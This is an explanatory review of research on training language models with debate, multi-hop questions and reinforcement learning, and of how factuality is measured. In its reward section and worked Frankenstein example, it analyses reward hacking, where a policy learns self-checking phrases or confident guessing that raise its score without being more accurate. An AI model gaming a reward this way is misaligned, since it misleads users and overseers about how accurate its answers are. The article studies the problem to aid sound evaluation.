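# Training language models on debate and multi-hop reasoning: does it make them more factual?

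## What is being trained, and how is factual accuracy measured?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next word of a text. After this first stage of training, it writes fluently but has a patchy memory of facts. Developers then train it further to change how it answers questions, and some of this training aims to teach habits of reasoning. In debate training, several models answer the same question and respond to one another. In training on multi-hop questions, a model has to link two or more facts, and each link is called a hop. To name the city where the author of *Frankenstein* was born, for example, it must first identify the author and then find her birthplace. Developers hope that such habits also make a model more factual, meaning that more of the claims in its output are true. In particular, they hope for fewer hallucinations,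 which are false or unsupported claims that a model states as fact.

Training uses examples that somebody selected or a score that a program, a model or a person gives to the output. Neither is a direct measure of truth, so the result depends heavily on which qualities of the output influence the selection or score. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The text it writes on the way to an answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

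### From a transcript to a training target

The term "debate" refers to two different procedures. In cooperative debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, without a judge picking a winner. In judged debate, models argue against each other and a judge decides who wins. Proponents of judged debate see it as a way for people to oversee systems more capable than they are. Both procedures produce transcripts, as does a single model reasoning alone, and developers can train models on this text through imitation, preference or reinforcement learning.

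Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, is the simplest training method. The developer collects good transcripts, such as debates that ended in the right answer, and trains the model to assign a higher probability to each next word in them. Every word counts equally, including the words of a false step that didn't lead to a wrong answer.

Preference learning trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. A pair might be the winning and losing speeches from a judged debate, or a revised answer and the original. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual method, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses during training. Each response receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more probable.

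In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote all these methods as one update, in which a coefficient sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each word. The coefficient is always 1 for imitation, while for the other methods it depends on a judgement of the response. The source of the responses also matters. The paper tested an intermediate method that imitates only those of the model's own solutions that reach the correct answer. On two mathematics benchmarks, this method worked clearly better when the solutions came from the current model than when they came from the model before training. The two versions performed similarly at first and separated later, as the model drifted away from its starting point.

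### The GRPO advantage

Shao and colleagues also introduced the reinforcement learning method that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call the workhorse of current reasoning training. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of G responses to the same question and obtains a reward r for each. It then computes an advantage for every response:

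$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A response's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward for its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. The group is the set of responses sampled for the same question, and Shao and colleagues sampled 64. When the reward arrives only at the end of a response, every word in it receives the same advantage. Training makes words with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A separate penalty keeps the model being trained from moving too far from a reference model.

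Because each response is scored relative to its group, a poor response is reinforced if the others are worse, and a group whose members all earn the same reward provides no training signal. For rewards that only mark responses right or wrong, Bay and Yearick derived that the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G−k))/G, where k is the number of correct responses out of G. For eight responses, that comes to 0.5 when four are correct, about 0.33 when only one is, and zero when all or none are. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, they estimated that 44 percent of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. Among common variants of the method, Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all the same.

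GRPO trains the model to increase whatever the rewards measure, and does so just as efficiently whether or not that is truth. The rewards come from outside the formula, which has no term for truth.

### What the reward looks at

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks that answer against a reference, and the reward is a fixed amount if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe such rewards as requiring few resources and being comparatively hard to exploit. They also note that models can reach correct final answers through incorrect reasoning and still receive the full outcome reward.

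A process reward scores the intermediate steps of a trace or a search, often with a process reward model trained for that purpose. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, found that the advantage of scoring steps is less clear in reinforcement learning than in choosing among finished answers.

A heuristic reward scores features that tend to accompany good reasoning, such as length, format or connecting words, without checking whether the answer is true. Developers often add a small heuristic reward to an outcome reward. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was rewarded partly for correct answers and partly for putting its reasoning between the prescribed tags. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) left format rewards out of its mathematics training on the grounds that they can hinder exploration. Pan and colleagues also class exact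 answer matching as one of the "handcrafted heuristics", although, unlike counting connecting words, it tests correctness against a reference answer.

A judge is a language model or person whose verdict on an output serves as the reward. When the judge is a model, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It works where no reference answer exists, but it introduces the judge's biases. Pan and colleagues mention a preference for outputs in the judge's own style and sensitivity to the order in which it reads the candidates. Of all these rewards, a fact-checking reward comes closest to measuring factuality. It breaks the output into claims and compares each with a source such as Wikipedia.

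Each reward is a measurable proxy for a quality that the designer cares about. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured reward without improving that quality, or while harming it. The size of the problem is the gap between measured and intended reward. Reward hacking can happen without any scheming by the model. If traces containing "let me double-check that" receive higher rewards than traces without it, the update makes the phrase more probable, whether or not the model checks anything.

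### Measures of factuality

Spotting such a gap requires a separate measure of the intended quality. Factuality has several measures, which do not always rise and fall together. Some test accuracy about a text the model is given, while others test accuracy about the world at large. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the newer Gemini 3 Pro at staying faithful to a supplied document (74.2 to 69.0 percent), but lower on questions answered from memory (63.2 to 76.4 percent).

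Multi-hop benchmarks can fall on either side of that line, depending on whether researchers supply the relevant passages, let the model search for them, or withhold them. The most common is *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which has about 113,000 questions built from Wikipedia. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) reports that 80 percent are bridge questions, which require the reader to first identify an entity that the question does not name, such as the author in the *Frankenstein* question. The rest ask for a comparison. The later 2WikiMultihopQA draws on both Wikipedia articles and the Wikidata database.

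Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) created *MuSiQue* because they thought models could largely solve earlier multi-hop question sets by shortcuts. They combined single-hop questions into 25,000 questions of two to four hops, choosing pairs in which answering one question requires the answer to the other. A model limited to single-hop reasoning scored 30 points lower on *MuSiQue* than on earlier sets.

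Scoring on these sets mostly means comparing strings. Exact match gives 1 if the answer equals the reference after trivial clean-up, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference is "London" and a model answers "Somers Town, London", which is correct and more specific, exact match gives 0. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.5. Lists of accepted aliases, which MuSiQue supplies, reduce this underscoring of correct answers but don't eliminate it.

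Neither score measures how the model reached its answer, so HotpotQA also requires models to identify the sentences that support it. *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019) lists results in which the original baseline system matched the reference answer on 44 percent of questions, but matched both the answer and the exact set of supporting sentences on under 12 percent. Some of that gap comes from strict matching of sentence boundaries, but a correct answer is still weak evidence of correct reasoning.

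Unlike the measures above, SimpleQA scores a model higher for declining a question than for answering it wrongly. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark, which has 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer. It includes only questions on which at least one OpenAI model had failed. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline score is also a harmonic mean, here of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among those attempted.

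Wei and colleagues concede that this harmonic-mean score can still favour guessing, and offer an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for a wrong answer. Under that rule, guessing raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right exceeds p/(1+p), which is one half at p = 1 and nine tenths at p = 9. The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. In their results, GPT-4o answered 38.2 percent of questions correctly and 60.8 percent wrongly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 percent correctly and 36.1 percent wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-4o scores higher on the harmonic mean (38.4 to 35.0) but lower with a penalty of one point per error (−22.6 to −7.2).

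Benchmarks still differ in how they score abstention. *Composition Collapse* (2026), which tests whether models can combine facts they know, scores it as incorrect for any real-world fact that the training data could have covered. The grading and the answer key also need checking. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compared graders on 240 randomly chosen replies to short factual questions. A language model using the SimpleQA template agreed with the human-and-model reference labels on 97.1 percent of replies, while a rule-based string matcher agreed on 83.8 percent. Wei and colleagues estimated the error rate of SimpleQA's answer key at around 3 percent. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, later cut the set to 1,000 questions to remove wrong labels and duplicates and to balance the topics.

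A paragraph of prose needs a different instrument, because it can be partly true. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a response y into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and counted the share that a knowledge source C supports. With A for the list of atomic facts in y:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

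A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues used it to score biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. Based on human annotation, ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent and InstructGPT, an older model, scored 42.5 percent. ChatGPT declined to answer 14.2 percent of the prompts, compared with 0.5 percent for InstructGPT, which probably raised ChatGPT's score.

As that last comparison shows, FActScore's main limitation is that it measures precision and ignores how much a response leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less or declining hard prompts. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes a common remedy, which adds recall up to a target of K supported facts. With K set at 20, a response with one true claim has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05, and their harmonic mean is just under 0.10. A less obvious fault is that FActScore checks each fact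 alone. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley that mixed up a football coach and a swimmer of that name. It scored 100 percent because Wikipedia supported every sentence about one Hanley or the other.

### Why a gain in mathematics is not a gain in factuality

Much of the evidence on these training methods comes from mathematics, where reference answers are plentiful and programs can check a model's answers against them. In a typical example, Shao and colleagues used GRPO to raise the accuracy of a model's mathematical answers from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy also rose on mathematics benchmarks outside the training data.

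A mathematics problem contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so a model can check a step by redoing the calculation, and the second attempt is real evidence about the first. A person's birthplace cannot be derived from the wording of a question, so the model must have stored it. If it has stored the wrong one, rereading the trace adds no new information. Mathematics benchmarks also tend to score a blank and a wrong answer alike, so a policy can raise its score by always answering, a habit that SimpleQA's penalty is designed to expose.

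Reinforcement learning on mathematics might still improve factual answers, since a model may fail to use a fact it has learned and a longer reasoning trace might help it recall that fact. Shao and colleagues found that pretraining a small model on mathematical text raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, from 24.5 to 32.3 percent. But that pretraining included 150 billion tokens (word pieces) of new text, and reinforcement learning that rewards final answers adds none. Its effect on factual accuracy therefore has to be measured directly, on factual questions.

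### One question, four traces

The *Frankenstein* question is simple enough to show what each reward does. Mary Shelley, who was born in London, published the novel in 1818. Her husband, Percy Bysshe Shelley, was born at Field Place, near Horsham in Sussex. He wrote the preface to the first edition, which didn't name an author, and some early readers thought he had written the book. Her mother, Mary Wollstonecraft, was also born in London and died in 1797, within days of giving birth to her. Both wrong names below are therefore easy mistakes to make.

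Suppose that a policy produces a group of four traces:

- A, full of phrases such as "wait, let me verify this", concludes that Percy Shelley wrote the book and that he was born near Horsham. It answers "Horsham".
- B is terse: Mary Shelley, London.
- C has as many self-checking phrases as A. It names Mary Wollstonecraft as the author and answers "London", a right answer reached over a false hop.
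- D says that it does not know.

The fact-checking reward here is the share of a trace's claims that are correct, counting only claims about who wrote the book and where that person was born. A and C each get the first wrong and the second right, so they score 0.5. D makes neither claim, so its share is undefined. FActScore would leave D out of the average, but a training reward must have a value for every trace, so the table shows both obvious choices for D. Each cell gives the reward and then the GRPO advantage.

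| Trace | Outcome | Self-checking phrases | True claims, abstaining = 0 | True claims, abstaining = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Percy Shelley, Horsham | 0 → −1 | 1 → +1 | 0.5 → 0 | 0.5 → −1 |
| B: Mary Shelley, London | 1 → +1 | 0 → −1 | 1 → +1.41 | 1 → +1 |
| C: Mary Wollstonecraft, London | 1 → +1 | 1 → +1 | 0.5 → 0 | 0.5 → −1 |
| D: abstains | 0 → −1 | 0 → −1 | 0 → −1.41 | 1 → +1 |

For the outcome column the mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, hence advantages of plus or minus 1. In the third column the mean is again 0.5 but the rewards spread less, with a standard deviation of about 0.354, and 0.5/0.354 gives 1.41. (Some implementations, such as the one in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), divide by G−1 when computing the variance. The figures then shrink to 0.87 and 1.22, with the same signs.)

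The outcome reward reinforces any trace that answers "London", so it raises the probability of C as much as that of B. Because every word of a trace shares the same advantage, the statement that Wollstonecraft wrote *Frankenstein* also becomes more probable. The reward lowers the probability of an honest "I don't know" as much as that of the confident error in A, so a policy trained this way on questions it cannot answer learns to guess.

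The reward for self-checking phrases does worse. It reinforces the two traces that contain a false claim and suppresses the only one that names the right city and makes no false claims. If a model were trained this way, measured reward would rise steadily while the answers became no more accurate, which is a clear case of reward hacking.

Counting true claims favors B, as it should, but what else the policy learns depends on the score for D, which abstains. If abstaining scores 0, D ranks last in the group, and training neither encourages nor discourages A, even though it names the wrong author and city. If abstaining scores 1, training encourages B and D equally, and a policy could earn full reward by declining every question.

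The outcome for C is even less certain, because it depends on how the checker divides the text. If the checker also extracts from each answering trace the claim that the author of *Frankenstein* was born in the city given, C has two true claims out of three and A has one. With abstaining scored at 0, C's advantage rises from 0 to +0.45, so training does reinforce the false hop. Min and colleagues' human annotators had a label, "irrelevant", that covered facts that depend on an earlier unsupported one, and the published scores count such facts against the response. Applying that label to the birthplaces of Percy Shelley and Wollstonecraft reduces the rewards of both A and C to zero, with an advantage of −0.58 each.

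## Does debate between models beat asking one model several times?

Training a model on debates is worthwhile only if debating gives better answers than methods that take less compute. The main such method is to ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Researchers can compare the two without training anything, because existing models will debate when prompted. The experiments below all use existing models, and most test cooperative debate.

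Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set the pattern that many later studies follow. They gave the same question to several copies of ChatGPT, called agents. In the first round, each agent answered alone. A program then pasted the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asked for an updated response, a step it could repeat for further rounds. In one word problem about a treasure chest, one agent first answered 225 gems and another answered 595, which was correct. After reading the second agent's working, the first changed its answer to 560, then to 595 in the next round.

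Most of their experiments used three agents and two rounds, with these results in percent:

| Task | Single answer | Single agent, asked to reflect | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | not reported | 73.8 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | not reported | 71.1 |

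The generated biographies were compared with reference facts about 524 computer scientists. When the model was unsure of a fact, the agents tended to disagree about it and to leave it out of the final biography.

The vote column is empty for both factual tasks, so those results do not distinguish the effect of discussion from that of drawing several answers. On the two mathematical tasks, debate beat the vote but used at least twice as many model calls. Its lead on school mathematics was only 4 points, with error margins of nearly 4 points on each score.

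### What a majority vote already achieves

Voting works because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose a model picks the right one of two options 60 percent of the time. The majority of five independent answers is then right 68 percent of the time. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 32 percent of the time. Voting therefore amplifies whichever answer the model gives most often, so it can't correct a false claim that the model makes most of the time. Debate would be worth the compute if it could correct such claims.

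*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate among five agents with a vote over their first answers on seven benchmarks. It tested three forms of debate, which differ in who reads whose answers, and ran each for two, three or five rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 percent, the best debate 73.8 percent, and the vote 76.9 percent. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 percent. The vote took five calls per question, compared with fifteen for these debates.

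With Qwen, however, the vote's lead came from mathematics. On arithmetic it scored 99 percent, while a two-round debate in which every agent read every other agent's answers scored 76 percent. On the five benchmarks outside mathematics, that debate matched or slightly beat the vote. With Llama, the vote led on three of those five. On the medical exam questions, the closest of these to a test of factual answers, debate was ahead by 1 point with Qwen and behind by 3 points with Llama. The two methods are therefore roughly tied on factual questions, which does not justify making three times as many calls for debate.

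### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect little from discussion. They represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. When the agent reads its peers' answers, it adds one count for each answer it sees. Let S be the total before the round, p the agent's probability of giving the right answer, n the number of answers it reads and c the number of those that are right. Its new probability is

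$$p' = \frac{Sp + c}{S + n}$$

If an agent reads agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of c is np. Its expected new probability is then (Sp + np)/(S + n), which equals p. This makes the probability a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value.

For example, an agent with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one has a p of 0.6. After it reads five answers, including its own, p rises to 0.8 if all five are right and falls to 0.3 if all five are wrong. The average of p over every possible set of answers is still 0.6.

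The theorem concerns each agent's belief, and the group's vote can still get worse. Voting depends on the agents making independent errors, and discussion makes their answers more alike. If five agents are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 68 percent of the time. In the extreme case, they debate until they always agree, and if each is still right 60 percent of the time, the vote's accuracy falls to 60 percent. The effect was milder in the experiments. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat across rounds, but with Qwen the accuracy of the vote after an all-read-all debate fell from 73.8 percent with two rounds to 70.5 percent with five.

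One of the argument's two strong assumptions is that an agent counts its peers' answers and ignores their reasons. If so, an agent that reads only wrong answers must become less likely to give the right one. But Du and colleagues found math problems on which every agent started with a wrong answer and the debate still reached the right one, so the reasons agents give sometimes affect the outcome, not just the number of agents giving each answer.

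The other assumption is that peers are on average as reliable as the agent. This holds for copies of one model that all read one another, but in a mixed group, agents weaker than their peers should improve and stronger ones should get worse. Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed groups, but there it applies to a collective measure instead of each agent's belief.

Giving right answers more influence than wrong ones also breaks the martingale. Choi and colleagues showed this by using the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was right. On formal logic questions, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50.0 to 68.3 percent. Because the answer key isn't available in practice, they also tried steering agents toward the majority's answer. That raised average accuracy for two-round debate with Qwen from 73.3 to 76.3 percent, still just below the plain vote.

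Even without such steering, debate probably moves agents toward right answers more in mathematics than on factual questions, because they can check one another's calculations.

### Equal budgets on multi-hop questions

A developer could also let one agent think for longer instead of generating more answers. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this on FRAMES, a set of multi-hop questions about world knowledge, and on the four-hop questions in MuSiQue. They limited the number of thinking tokens each system could use, with six limits ranging from 100 to 10,000. A single agent could use all the tokens, while five multi-agent designs divided them among their agents. In the debate design, two agents answered and criticized each other's answers, then a separate model call used the answers and criticisms to write the final answer.

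At every cap above 100 tokens, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. Averaged over four models and both question sets, it scored 41.8 percent at 1,000 tokens, against 38.8 percent for debate. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6 percent and debate 42.0 percent. Debate did better at 100 tokens, with 37.0 percent against 29.0 percent, but 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning.

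These averages combine models that responded very differently to debate. On MuSiQue, with a cap of 5,000 tokens, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 41.9 percent alone and 35.7 percent in debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 41.9 percent alone, but 47.0 percent in debate. With a longer prompt that got it to analyse the question before answering, a single Gemini agent reached 45.5 percent, so much of debate's advantage probably came from analysis that the single agent had skipped. Models could use fewer tokens than the cap allowed, and the token counts for Gemini are approximate.

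The study did not include a plain majority vote. In the closest design, a judge chose among independent answers, and debate did as well or better on average at every cap. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) also cites a workshop study that compared debate with voting over one model's answers, with running time matched. Debate scored 1.3 points higher, a difference within the margin of uncertainty. The workshop study used multiple-choice questions that models answered from memory.

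Tran and Kiela explain their result with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A message that an agent writes from its context cannot contain more information about the right answer than the context does. An ideal reader of the whole context therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. But real models are not ideal readers, and when Tran and Kiela replaced 70 percent of the context's tokens with random ones, a chain of agents outperformed a single agent. The agents in that test solved the question in successive steps, so the result doesn't show that debate would help in the same way.

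### Fact-checking on fixed evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues controlled the evidence as well as the compute. They used 300 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. For each claim, they gave every system the same passages, which mixed the relevant evidence with passages written for other claims. The system had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting, or was insufficient.

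A small Qwen model gave the right verdict on 186 claims when asked once. Asking it five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking a majority vote raised that to 196. A third system, called a Tribunal, used about as many tokens as the vote but was right on only 164.

In the Tribunal, one role collects quotations for the claim and another separately collects quotations against it. A third judges each quotation without knowing which side proposed it, and a program derives the verdict. This is not cooperative debate, so the comparison tests whether assigning opposing roles is a better use of model calls than asking one model several times. It provides less evidence about what happens when agents revise their answers after reading one another's.

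Most of the Tribunal's deficit came from abstaining. Its verdicts were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the single call's verdicts of supported, refuted or conflicting. But it abstained on 132 of the 300 claims, and the single call was right on 63 of those. It also almost never returned "conflicting", which was the right verdict for 45 claims. Replacing the Tribunal's abstentions with the single call's verdicts gave 195 right answers, one fewer than the vote.

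### How correct agents come to give wrong answers

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate can make groups of models less accurate. The researchers formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and compared the accuracy of each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and in seven on MMLU, where the largest drop was 12 points, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. On school mathematics, accuracy rose in six groups.

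Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they changed wrong answers to right ones. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce the number of right answers they abandoned.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, measured the pressure from a majority using logic puzzles in which the solver must work out who is lying. Agents that started a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97 percent of the time. For agents that started in a wrong majority, the figure was 34.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and as low as 3.6 percent with the smaller Flash-Lite.

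Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* that agents often change their answers without any influence from peers, so conformity doesn't explain every such change. They asked five GPT-4o agents 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam, and followed up on 1,040 questions where the agents disagreed. Each agent answered these again under three separate conditions, always starting from its first answer. It reconsidered alone, saw its peers' answers, or saw both their answers and reasoning.

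Agents changed their answers in 37 percent of the 5,200 agent-question pairs when they reconsidered alone. In 29.3 percent of the remaining pairs, the agent switched to a peer's answer when it saw its peers' answers. The study's strict definition counts only these switches as conformity.

| Type of change | Total | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
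| Stable alone, but took a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Stable in both of those conditions, but took a peer's answer on seeing the reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Even conformity corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled. This seems to contradict Wynn and colleagues, but the two studies counted changes on different questions. Hao and colleagues looked only at disputed questions, where just 37 percent of first answers were right, so there were more errors to correct than right answers to lose. Their agents were also copies of one fairly strong model. In the third row, the agents that only reasoning could persuade lost more right answers than they gained, which is less encouraging for debate.

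A correct minority also had little influence. When the researchers set the answers of four peers, agents finished with the right answer 14.0 percent of the time if one peer was right, 61.2 percent if two were, and 89.2 percent if three were.

On the disputed questions, the accuracy of individual agents rose from 36.9 to 42.2 percent when they reconsidered alone, and to 45.9 percent when they debated by reading their peers' answers and reasoning. Over all 4,900 questions, however, the majority was right 77.35 percent of the time in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong, and it used 57 percent more tokens.

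### Conditions that favour debate

The most serious defence of debate is that these experiments mostly used copies of one model, or rules that pushed agents toward agreement. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, studied pairs of different models that had to find errors in GPT-4's responses. The models tended to make different mistakes, so a referee who always sided with whichever model was right would have made 18 to 77 percent fewer errors than the better model alone. Consensus-seeking debate missed this potential gain because the stronger agent often gave up a correct judgement to agree with the weaker one.

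In Chen and colleagues' alternative, agents add missing evidence, support claims with quotations that a program checks, and state their confidence. A judge model then decides. They report that this method beat both voting and repeated sampling from one model on the same token budget, which is the best evidence here that debate can do better in a fair comparison. But the protocol changes several things at once, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from using different models.

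A mixed group can be less accurate than its best member alone. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, debate raised MMLU accuracy from 57.8 to 63.4 percent for a group with one agent from each model. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6 percent, so anyone who knew which model was strongest would have done better using only that model. Choi and colleagues got a smaller gain by giving copies of one model different professional roles. With these roles, debate scored 84.2 percent on medical questions, compared with 82.4 percent for the vote, but the vote remained more accurate on school mathematics.

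Having agents state their confidence has less support. Wu and colleagues found that letting agents see one another's confidence scores had no significant effect, while mixing strong models helped modestly. In their study, debate raised the share of four-player puzzles solved from 17.3 to 69.3 percent. Logic puzzles suit debate unusually well because agents can check each claim against the rules. The gain also overstates the value of discussion, since the debate used many more calls than the initial vote and GPT-5 could break ties.

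The case for debate is clearest when agents have different evidence. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) had three GPT-5.5 agents debate whether a claim followed from a fixed set of evidence, and debate neither consistently helped nor consistently failed. Because every agent had the same evidence, debate could not introduce a new source. But suppose one agent has a biography of Mary Shelley and two others wrongly remember that she was born near Horsham. A majority vote would return the error, whereas in a debate the first agent could quote the biography. Tran and Kiela's argument implies that a single agent that read all the material well should do at least as well, so the case for debate is strongest when no single agent can have or reliably use all the evidence. The experiments above did not test this case, because they gave every agent the same question and material.

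## Does training on cooperative debate teach more than majority voting does?

Without training on debates, models gain little more from debating than from a majority vote. Training on debates could still be useful. A developer would need to run the debates only for training and could then deploy a single model, and the training might make agents better at judging one another's answers. But if a trained model beats its untrained version, debate may not be the reason, because training on the same questions without debate might have helped as much. A fair test would compare the model with one trained in the same way on majority votes, or on correct answers alone.

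### Consensus as a training label

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, come closest to that comparison. In their method, MACA (Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment), three copies of a small model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise once. The majority answer after the revision becomes the label, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. Final traces that reach the majority answer count as preferred and the rest as rejected. The training questions were all math problems, 1,500 each from GSM8K, MATH and MathQA (multiple-choice word problems).

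The researchers tried four ways of training on these labels. Imitation uses only the preferred traces. A binary consensus reward, used with GRPO, gives 1 to a newly sampled response that matches the stored majority answer and 0 to any other. The other two are DPO and KTO, a related preference method that learns from single traces marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs. Averaging the published accuracies over four models (about 2 to 8 billion parameters) and the three question sets gives these percentages:

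| Training | One model alone | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 46.4 |
| Imitation of majority traces | 31.8 | 47.8 |
| Binary consensus reward | 38.6 | 55.8 |
| KTO | 44.2 | 59.0 |
| DPO | 46.6 | 59.2 |

Imitation did not help models answering alone. In that setting, a preference method was best in ten of the twelve combinations of model and question set, and the consensus reward was best in the other two. Samanta and colleagues think preference learning works better because it contrasts whole traces, while the consensus reward compares only final answers. They may be right, but the preference methods were also allowed to adjust more of the model's weights than the consensus reward was.

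Some of the improvement also came from models learning to finish within the length limit rather than from better reasoning. The researchers capped responses at 256 tokens, and untrained models often ran out of room before giving an answer. In Qwen's debates on GSM8K, training cut the share of responses without a usable answer from 13.8 to 0.6 percent. The gains persisted when the researchers lifted the limit, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

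### What the debate adds to the label

To test whether the discussion mattered, the researchers also trained models on the majority vote among first-round answers, which agents gave before reading each other's. With DPO, training on these votes raised a single model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH by an average of 5.7 points, while training on debate labels raised it by 13.3 points and did better for all four models on both datasets. This is the best evidence that training on debate can teach more than training on votes, at least in mathematics. However, each debate label required six responses and each vote label only three, so a vote over six independent answers would have been a fairer control.

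The training prompts for the debate-trained models also included their peers' reasoning. Removing it barely changed the average accuracy of a model answering alone (51.9 percent without it, 51.5 with it) and lowered the accuracy of the vote after a debate from 62.5 to 61.5 percent. Most of the benefit to a single model therefore seems to come from better labels and better traces rather than from practice at reading peers' reasoning.

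The comparison with training on correct answers is harder to interpret. With DPO, a single model averaged 49.1 percent after training on correct answers and 51.5 percent after training on the debate's majority answers. With GRPO, correct answers did better, by 44.5 to 42.8 percent. If models mainly learned which answers are right, correct answers should work better than majority answers in both cases. Majority answers may have done well because they yield DPO pairs whenever agents disagree, while correct answers yield them only if at least one agent is also right. Models may also be learning largely to finish promptly and reason consistently, which they can learn from wrong labels too.

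### How a wrong majority becomes the label

In one published debate, three agents were asked how far a car can travel on a full 12-gallon tank if it has used 4 gallons to travel 100 miles. One agent correctly answered 300 miles. The other two answered 48, and one of them wrote that it was confident in that answer after reading the correct solution. The label was the majority answer, 48. DPO therefore gets two pairs from this debate, each with a trace ending in 48 as the preferred response and the trace ending in 300 as the rejected one.

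The consensus reward also reinforces the wrong answer. Suppose the model samples eight new responses, of which five answer 48, two answer 300 and one answers something else. MACA's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, here 0.625, without dividing by the standard deviation. Each response of 48 gets an advantage of +0.375 and each response of 300 gets −0.625. If the reward were based on the correct answer, 300, the mean would be 0.25 and each response of 300 would get +0.75.

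How often this happens depends on how common the error is. Take the *Frankenstein* question again, and suppose that a model answers "Horsham" 80 percent of the time and "London" 20 percent, and that discussion changes nothing. The majority of three is then wrong with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

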